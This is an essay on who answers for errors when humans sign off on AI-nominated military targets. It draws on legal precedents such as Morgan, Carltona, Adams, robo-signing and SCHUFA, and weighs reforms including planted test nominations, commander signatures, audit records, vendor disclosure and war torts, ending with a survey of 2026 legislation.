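In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law allowed this only after a "full hearing", and the order referred to "careful consideration of the entire record". The agents brought fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. A stand-in had listened to the arguments instead.

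The Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that the agents could try to prove this, and that the order could not stand if they were right. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Staff could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider it. The wording of the order did not settle whether he had, because officials could then satisfy the law just by saying they had followed it. The Court left open whether the stand-in could have made the order himself. He had heard the case, but the man who took responsibility for the decision allegedly had not.

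The dispute lasted another five years. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declared the order void because the hearing had been inadequate. The Secretary issued a new order, and the agents challenged that too. A lower court let them question him about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In 1941, the Supreme Court upheld the new order and said that the questioning should never have happened, because courts must not "probe the mental processes" of such an official any more than those of a judge. The official making the decision therefore has to consider the evidence, but the people affected usually can't question him about whether he did. The Court later allowed an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

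Legally, *Morgan* hardly applies to targeting. The statute required a hearing, which targets don't get, and the Court contrasted the Secretary's duty with ordinary executive action. American judges also avoid reviewing strikes. In 2010, a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the 1998 US attack on a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory was a mistake, because it considered this a political question.

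The reasoning is still useful, because the duty to verify a target is more like the Secretary's duty to consider the evidence than a duty to sign a form. An investigator could also check whether the signature reflected a real review without breaching the 1941 limit. For example, if the software logged that a reviewer had the file open for 20 seconds, the investigator would not need to ask what the reviewer was thinking.

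### The minister who did not sign

British law more readily allows officials to act in someone else's name. During the Second World War, an assistant secretary at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory owned by a company called Carltona, using a power that regulations gave to the Commissioners of Works. The company objected that none of the commissioners had considered the case personally. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943. Lord Greene said that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all, so officials normally exercise ministers' powers on their behalf. He said the minister remains responsible to Parliament and would have to answer there for giving an important matter to an official too junior to handle it.

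Under this "Carltona principle", civil servants make countless decisions without asking for the minister's opinion, according to Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*. The Adams case showed a limit to the principle. In 1973, a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation allowed a junior minister to sign, but the power to detain arose only "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case. Adams twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him both times.

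The case reached the UK Supreme Court decades later, after government papers from 1974 revealed that a legal adviser had doubted whether such orders were valid. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), Lord Kerr put most weight on the wording of the legislation, but said that the gravity of the consequences also counts when deciding whether a minister must act personally. He noted that Merlyn Rees, a later Secretary of State, had managed to consider every such order himself. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, the court held that Whitelaw had to make the decision personally, so the order, the detention and the convictions were all unlawful.

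The British government wants Parliament to reverse this. In a ministerial statement, it called the Carltona principle vital and said there is no real doubt that the Secretary of State would have made the same decisions on the same material (UK Parliament, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, 2025). It was still defending the relevant clauses in the spring (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 19th May 2026*, 2026). The Bill has since passed its second reading in the House of Lords (The Irish Times, *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, 2026).

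Carltona is a good precedent for a commander who relies on staff. Under it, the minister answers for what the official does, so an army that followed it faithfully wouldn't turn its reviewers into crumple zones. But Lord Greene was talking about responsible officials, and his reasoning offers little support if the official didn't consider the case either.

There are reasons for and against applying the Adams ruling to war. Killing someone is graver than detaining them, which is a reason to require a particular person to decide. But few commanders could do what Rees did if software suggested 1,000 targets in a day. An army might also argue, as the British government did, that a proper review would have approved the same target. That may be true if the target was a real militant, but not if a proper review would have cleared him.

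### Ten thousand documents a month

After American house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, lenders tried to repossess so many homes that some of their employees did little except sign court papers. In many states, a lender had to support its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knew the facts. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which allows about a minute for each in an ordinary working month. He checked the figures, but he didn't read every paragraph, look for the exhibits or sign in front of a notary. Journalists called the practice "robo-signing".

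In 2010 a judge in Maine withdrew an earlier ruling against a homeowner, Nicole Bradbury, after her lawyers had questioned Stephan. The judge found that the lender's side had submitted the affidavit in bad faith and ordered it to pay her legal costs for challenging the document. Maine's highest court upheld the decision in 2011. The next year, five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement with the federal government and 49 states, worth about $25 billion, that also covered other abuses. In 2013 a judge sentenced Lorraine Brown to five years in prison. She had run a company that produced more than a million falsely signed mortgage documents.

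The lenders said that most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, which was probably true. The affidavits were still worthless, because an affidavit has value only if its signer knows that its contents are true. A reviewer's sign-off is more like an affidavit than a minister's order. If the file records that an analyst examined all the intelligence, but the analyst saw only a score, the record is false even if the target was a militant.

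But reviewers don't usually swear an oath, so approving a target without examining it would normally be a breach of duty rather than a lie to a court. It would also be much harder to discover than in Bradbury's case, because she was alive, knew that the lender was after her house and had lawyers who could question the man who signed. In Brown's case, the law also applied to someone who had organised the signing, but a person who organises hurried target reviews may not have told anyone to write anything false.

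### The score that decided the loan

European data protection law restricts significant decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could avoid this restriction by adding a human who approves whatever the software recommends, which Green calls a "rubber stamp" loophole. The law also gives people a right to human intervention, but Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review.

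In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, but the agency kept the details secret and said it only supplied a number, while the bank made the decision. The referring German court had found that a bank would refuse a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no proper explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the agency would claim it had decided nothing.

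The ruling does not bind armed forces on operations, because the EU regulation excludes national security. But it is the closest of the four to machine nomination, and its test is who really settled the outcome. If reviewers approve nearly everyone above a threshold, then by the same reasoning the score would count as the decision. The people who built the system and set the threshold would then have to explain that decision, no matter how many analysts had signed off on it.

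A court would find it harder to work out how strongly reviewers rely on the software. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. In the earlier example of 300 nominations, 30 of them wrong, the reviewer with 20 seconds per name agreed with the software 99% of the time. The reviewer with 20 minutes caught six times as many errors but still agreed 94% of the time. The rates look similar because most of the nominations were correct, so a court would need to know what the reviewers had examined as well as how often they rejected a nomination.

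### When does a sign-off confer legitimacy?

The cases support different conditions for each kind of legitimacy, although none of them settles the law of targeting.

| Kind of legitimacy | When a sign-off confers it | What can defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | The signer has the power to approve, and the law doesn't require someone else to judge the case personally | A rule like the one in the Adams case |
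| Proper procedure | People have carried out the checks that the rules require | A signature that vouches for a check nobody made |
| Public acceptance | Enough people believe that someone exercised judgement | News that nobody did, or that the data was poor |
| Moral justification | Somebody had good enough evidence about this target, and the signer had good reason to rely on them | Evidence that nobody examined, or that never reached the person deciding |

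Having many people contribute to a strike doesn't by itself defeat any of these. Carltona rests on the assumption that many people contribute to a minister's decisions. Shared judgement can also be better than one person's. In a hospital, a radiologist reads the scan, a pathologist examines the tissue and a surgeon operates without repeating their work. The patient has good reason to trust the result because someone competent has answered each question and the surgeon knows who answered it.

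A kill chain could work the same way. One person might establish who the target is, another whether civilians live in the building, and a third what the attack would achieve. A commander who knew that each had examined the evidence could sign without redoing their work, and the signature would still rest on real judgement.

Problems arise when nobody answers one of the questions, or when the answer doesn't reach the person who needs it, as reportedly happened at Minab with the analyst's 2019 correction. The officer who approved the attack probably had the authority to do so, but still didn't have the missing answer, and getting another signature from someone reading the same outdated entry wouldn't have changed that.

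Sometimes the decision behind a sign-off is a judgement about a whole list rather than about any individual. By the officers' account, the Israeli army made such a judgement when it adopted Lavender's lists despite the known error rate, and whoever was responsible could try to defend it. But when reviewers approve the names one at a time, each file appears to record a judgement about that particular person. If the 10% error rate in the army's sample held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were wrong, and no individual file would show that anyone had accepted that many errors.

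## How could responsibility be matched to control?

If thousands of the names on a target list are wrong and no file shows who accepted those errors, an army can respond in two ways. It can give reviewers enough control to catch the errors, so that they deserve the responsibility their sign-off implies. Or it can assign responsibility to the people who already have control because they set the pace, the threshold and the quality of the data. The first option takes time, and the second needs the consent of senior officers who would be worse off under it.

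### What counts as meaningful human control?

The goal of the first approach is usually called "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They extended Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control from a person to a whole system of people and machines. Such a system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control.

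The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If an officer would spare a man on learning that he had borrowed his brother's phone, the system needs some way of detecting this and removing him as a target. According to the Lavender officers, their system had no way to do this.

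The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A reviewer who has never seen the error rate doesn't meet this condition, but the officer who ordered the accuracy check might.

Neither condition requires a human to approve every target, so an army can't satisfy them just by adding a reviewer. But tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count. A system that lowers its threshold whenever a commander wants more targets is very responsive to that commander's reasons. The condition protects civilians only if the reasons include sparing them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also don't say how responsive a system has to be.

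Four researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to turn the idea into engineering practice. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) treat a moral crumple zone as a design fault that leaves a person to make a decision without the necessary time or information. They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. Setting a threshold is prior control, and checking a name is closer to real-time control. People exercising prior control have more time to think but know less about the case, so the researchers would make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and leave late adjustments to the people on the spot.

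Their standard is stricter than most armies would accept. It rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Software that determines which names an analyst sees surely has that influence, so on a literal reading almost all nomination software fails. A more practical requirement would be evidence that human review changes the outcome.

### Asking reviewers, and testing them

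Devitt proposes two tools for finding out whether a job is "cooking" the people who do it. One adds questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an experienced person back through a real incident and asks what they noticed and considered at each decision. An interviewer might ask a target reviewer whether they felt free to reject a particular name, and who they thought would be held responsible if it was wrong. If the reviewers all name the commander and the commander names the reviewers, the army learns before anyone has died that each expects the other to be held responsible.

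The other tool comes from workplace health and safety. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw tells the employer to guard it, however careful the workers are. Devitt proposes that militaries treat the cognitive and psychological risks of working with AI similarly, as hazards to identify and manage. This could change who is held responsible for an error, because an employer who knows about a hazard and leaves it in place is at fault even if a worker also made a mistake.

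Both tools depend heavily on what reviewers are willing to report, and an analyst may not admit to an interviewer from their own army that they approve names without reading them. Reviewers can also feel responsible without having control. An army could improve its scores with shorter shifts and better counselling while approving just as many wrong targets.

A more direct method is to mix known false nominations into the queue. Airport software similarly inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of ordinary luggage to test whether screeners notice them. If an army plants 50 false nominations and a reviewer rejects 10, the reviewer has caught 20 percent. At that rate, 24 of every 30 real errors would get through. With only 50 planted nominations, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent.

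Rejecting 20 percent of the incorrect nominations doesn't show that the reviewer is exercising judgement, because someone who rejected every fifth name without reading it would score about the same. The army therefore also has to include nominations it knows to be correct in the test. If the reviewer rejects 10 of 50 correct nominations too, the review adds nothing. If the reviewer rejects only one, they are detecting real errors, though not often enough.

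The test is most useful for comparing working conditions. An army could give reviewers similar files with either 20 seconds or 20 minutes per file, and measure how many errors they miss because of the pace and how many because of the data. A commander who has seen a score of 20 percent can no longer treat a sign-off as good evidence that a target is correct.

The most obvious danger is that someone bombs a planted target. To prevent this, the planted files would have to describe invented people or places, and the system would have to remove the files before they reached any target list. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted files.

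Rejection rates can also turn into quotas. A commander who hears that good reviewers reject 10 percent of names may start to demand 10 percent, and tired analysts will reject names at the end of a shift just to reach it. An army can reduce this risk by scoring analysts only on the planted files, not on how many real ones they reject, and by using the results to change the job before using them to rank analysts.

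The usual objection to careful review is that it slows targeting, and speed is much of the reason for buying the software. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports legislative oversight of AI in targeting but warns that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The objection is much stronger for a mobile rocket launcher that is about to fire than for a planned campaign. At the Iran campaign's average daily rate, 20-minute checks would occupy only about 15 analysts. An army could keep the short check for urgent targets like the launcher and require the long one for buildings, since they don't move.

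### Moving the signature up

An army can take the second approach by requiring the officer who sets the working conditions to sign a statement before a unit uses the software. The statement would specify how many names each reviewer will handle in an hour, what share of nominations is likely to be wrong, how many of those errors reviewers catch in tests, and how old the data may be. The data standard should also cover what the system has been trained to recognise as protected. Devitt points out that if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected sites, the system won't prioritise detecting or protecting civilians.

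Suppose the software nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch 20 percent of the errors without rejecting anyone correctly nominated. The officer would be signing for 80 wrong targets among 980 approvals. Some officers might defend that figure and others would refuse to sign, but the decision would be theirs. The reviewer would answer only for doing worse than the statement assumed. This proposal would change who answers for an error more than most of the others would. It also fits American doctrine, which already makes the commander responsible for validating targets but doesn't require anyone to record how many errors they are accepting.

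Senior signatures can become routine too. A general who signs forty of these statements a week is no better a safeguard than the mortgage employee who signed 10,000 documents. The best protection is to keep the signatures rare, with one for each system and campaign. Each signature would lapse when the threshold, the data or the pace changed. Under that rule, lowering Lavender's threshold on a day when targets ran short would have required a new signature.

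Officers may also prefer not to order the test, because a written error rate could become evidence of recklessness. The test therefore has to be compulsory and run by somebody outside the command. The US Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would give some of this work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

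*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, would impose a different penalty on the command for errors. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The proposal is modeled on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. A command that could lose its targeting software would have a strong reason to care about bad data. But its enemies would have a reason to fake or exaggerate civilian deaths, and the command would have a reason to dispute real ones. The rule would therefore need someone independent to judge the evidence within days.

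### Records, reports and vendors

Dividing blame fairly requires a record of what was on the reviewer's screen, which files they opened, how long they spent and any warnings they were shown. A partial record could make the reviewer look negligent, for example by showing that they closed a file after 20 seconds but not that 300 more names were waiting. The record must therefore also include the queue, the deadline, any refusals that superiors overruled and the name of anyone who bypassed an alert.

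Secrecy is the main obstacle, because the army would hold these records and could classify them. An inspector with a security clearance and no ties to the command could read them and give the family a summary without revealing intelligence sources. This would only partly solve the problem, since the state would still be investigating itself.

Unlike records, which help after a strike, no-fault reporting can expose a problem beforehand. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. It helps that NASA doesn't license or discipline pilots, so a military version should be run by a body outside the reviewer's chain of command.

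Under such a scheme, a reviewer who kept finding phones in the wrong hands could report it without confessing to a superior. This would barely change who answers for that reviewer's past errors, but the people in charge would find it harder to plead ignorance. If they had already received thirty reports about borrowed phones, the next such error would be mostly their fault. The objection is that nobody should be able to escape punishment for a wrongful killing by filling in a form. If the military copied aviation and excluded accidents, the scheme would mainly cover near misses. These are still worth collecting because they can reveal the same faults before anyone is hurt. NASA also publishes many of its reports, which an army would be reluctant to do.

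Vendors usually know things about the software that reviewers don't. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A single average would hide that drop. If vendors had to disclose error rates for each set of conditions, and say when an update changed them, reviewers would know when to check targets more carefully. Vendors would be responsible for errors caused by known weaknesses they hid, and commanders for errors caused by ignoring the weaknesses vendors disclosed.

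Vendors can object that the figures are trade secrets, or that the army chose the threshold. American law often protects contractors who build equipment to government-approved specifications. But in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court made that protection depend partly on whether the contractor had warned the government about dangers known to the contractor but not to the government, so a duty to disclose would build on existing law.

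A bill before Congress may define contractors too narrowly for this purpose. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a "covered contractor" as a company that develops or provides a frontier AI model for the Pentagon. This might exclude a firm that supplied only an ordinary image classifier or a program that scores phone records, although such software can put a civilian on a target list just as easily.

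### Paying without proving fault

Rebecca Crootof, one of the three law professors who listed the roles of a human in the loop, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable when autonomous weapons seriously violate the laws of war, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She compared this to how industrial accidents led to modern tort law, under which a company can owe compensation without anyone having committed a crime. In a 2022 article, she proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks.

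Her later proposal would avoid the dispute over whether a reasonable mistake makes an attack lawful. The families in Minab would need to show only that an American attack had harmed them, without having to prove that somebody should have known about the school or find out which analyst had revalidated it as a target.

This changes who is accountable, since the state pays whether or not a reviewer is found guilty. The objection is that it may provide compensation without blame. A rich country could treat the payments as a running cost, and the officer who set the threshold might never hear about them. Taking the money from the responsible command's budget would help, as would publishing the cause of each error. Such a system needs the agreement of the states that carry out the most air strikes, which would also have the most to lose from it.

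### What governments have done

Congress came closer to regulating software that nominates targets in 2026 than before, though mostly in draft legislation. The table compares the proposals above with the closest Senate and House measures, as Just Security and the Arms Control Association describe them.

| Reform | Who would answer for an error | Nearest measure before Congress in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
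| Better conditions for review | The reviewer, with more justice | Training to question and override the software (Senate draft) |
| Signature by whoever sets the conditions | The commander | A designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements (Senator Adam Schiff's bill) |
| Records of what the reviewer saw | Whoever the evidence points to | Records of target selection data and logic (Senate draft) |
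| No-fault reporting | No change for past errors, but superiors for repeated ones | Collections of AI incidents (both chambers) |
| Vendor duties | The vendor, for what it concealed | Gillibrand's bill, for suppliers of frontier models |
| War torts | The state | None |

Schiff's bill goes furthest towards moving responsibility to more senior people, but a "class of engagements" could be broad enough to permit almost anything. The Senate's defence bill has a weaker provision, which calls for a clear and accountable human chain of command.

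The same draft defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) uses similar wording and adds "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility". But a hurried reviewer can have that power without the time or evidence to use it well. Just Security notes that the bills don't settle how much time, information or independence an operator needs, or address the pace of strikes.

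The House version would extend the Pentagon's autonomy directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change", because the rule would cover software that develops targets as well as weapons that attack them. According to a summary from the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the new policy would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability. The Pentagon would write the details, so the effect on reviewers would depend on whether it limited their workload.

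None of this was law by the start of December. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 in June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). A vote to take it up on the Senate floor failed in July despite a majority of 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's text. Negotiators could still drop any of these measures.

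On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but doesn't write the defence bill, took evidence on military AI. Its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon or a vendor. The hearing didn't change who is responsible for AI-enabled decisions, but witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep those decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

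The Pentagon has meanwhile cut back the staff who work to prevent and investigate civilian harm. Just Security reports that their resources have fallen drastically since early 2025, although the policies remain on paper. The Trump administration also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites an unnamed official as saying that Congress would have to change the law first. Kelly's bill would write a civilian-harm office into law. Without such staff, commanders have less help anticipating errors and fewer people look for the causes afterwards, so an inquiry is more likely to look no further than the people already named in the file.

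International efforts have produced principles but few duties. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a panel that the Dutch government launched in 2023, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report recommends building responsibility into military AI from the design stage onwards and keeping humans accountable for its use, but it can't bind any government. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed principles that included human responsibility and clear chains of command, but the United States and China did not.

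The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, and governments have since begun to exchange views on it. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch drew on its research into Israel's digital tools in Gaza to argue for attention to more than autonomous weapons. The longer-running talks in Geneva cover only those weapons. Article 36 urged states to move to treaty negotiations at the 2026 review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons, and to address AI-led targeting separately. The second request matters more for reviewers, because a treaty that restricted only weapons without human approval would give armies a new reason to put a person in front of the software, whether or not that person had time to read the file.
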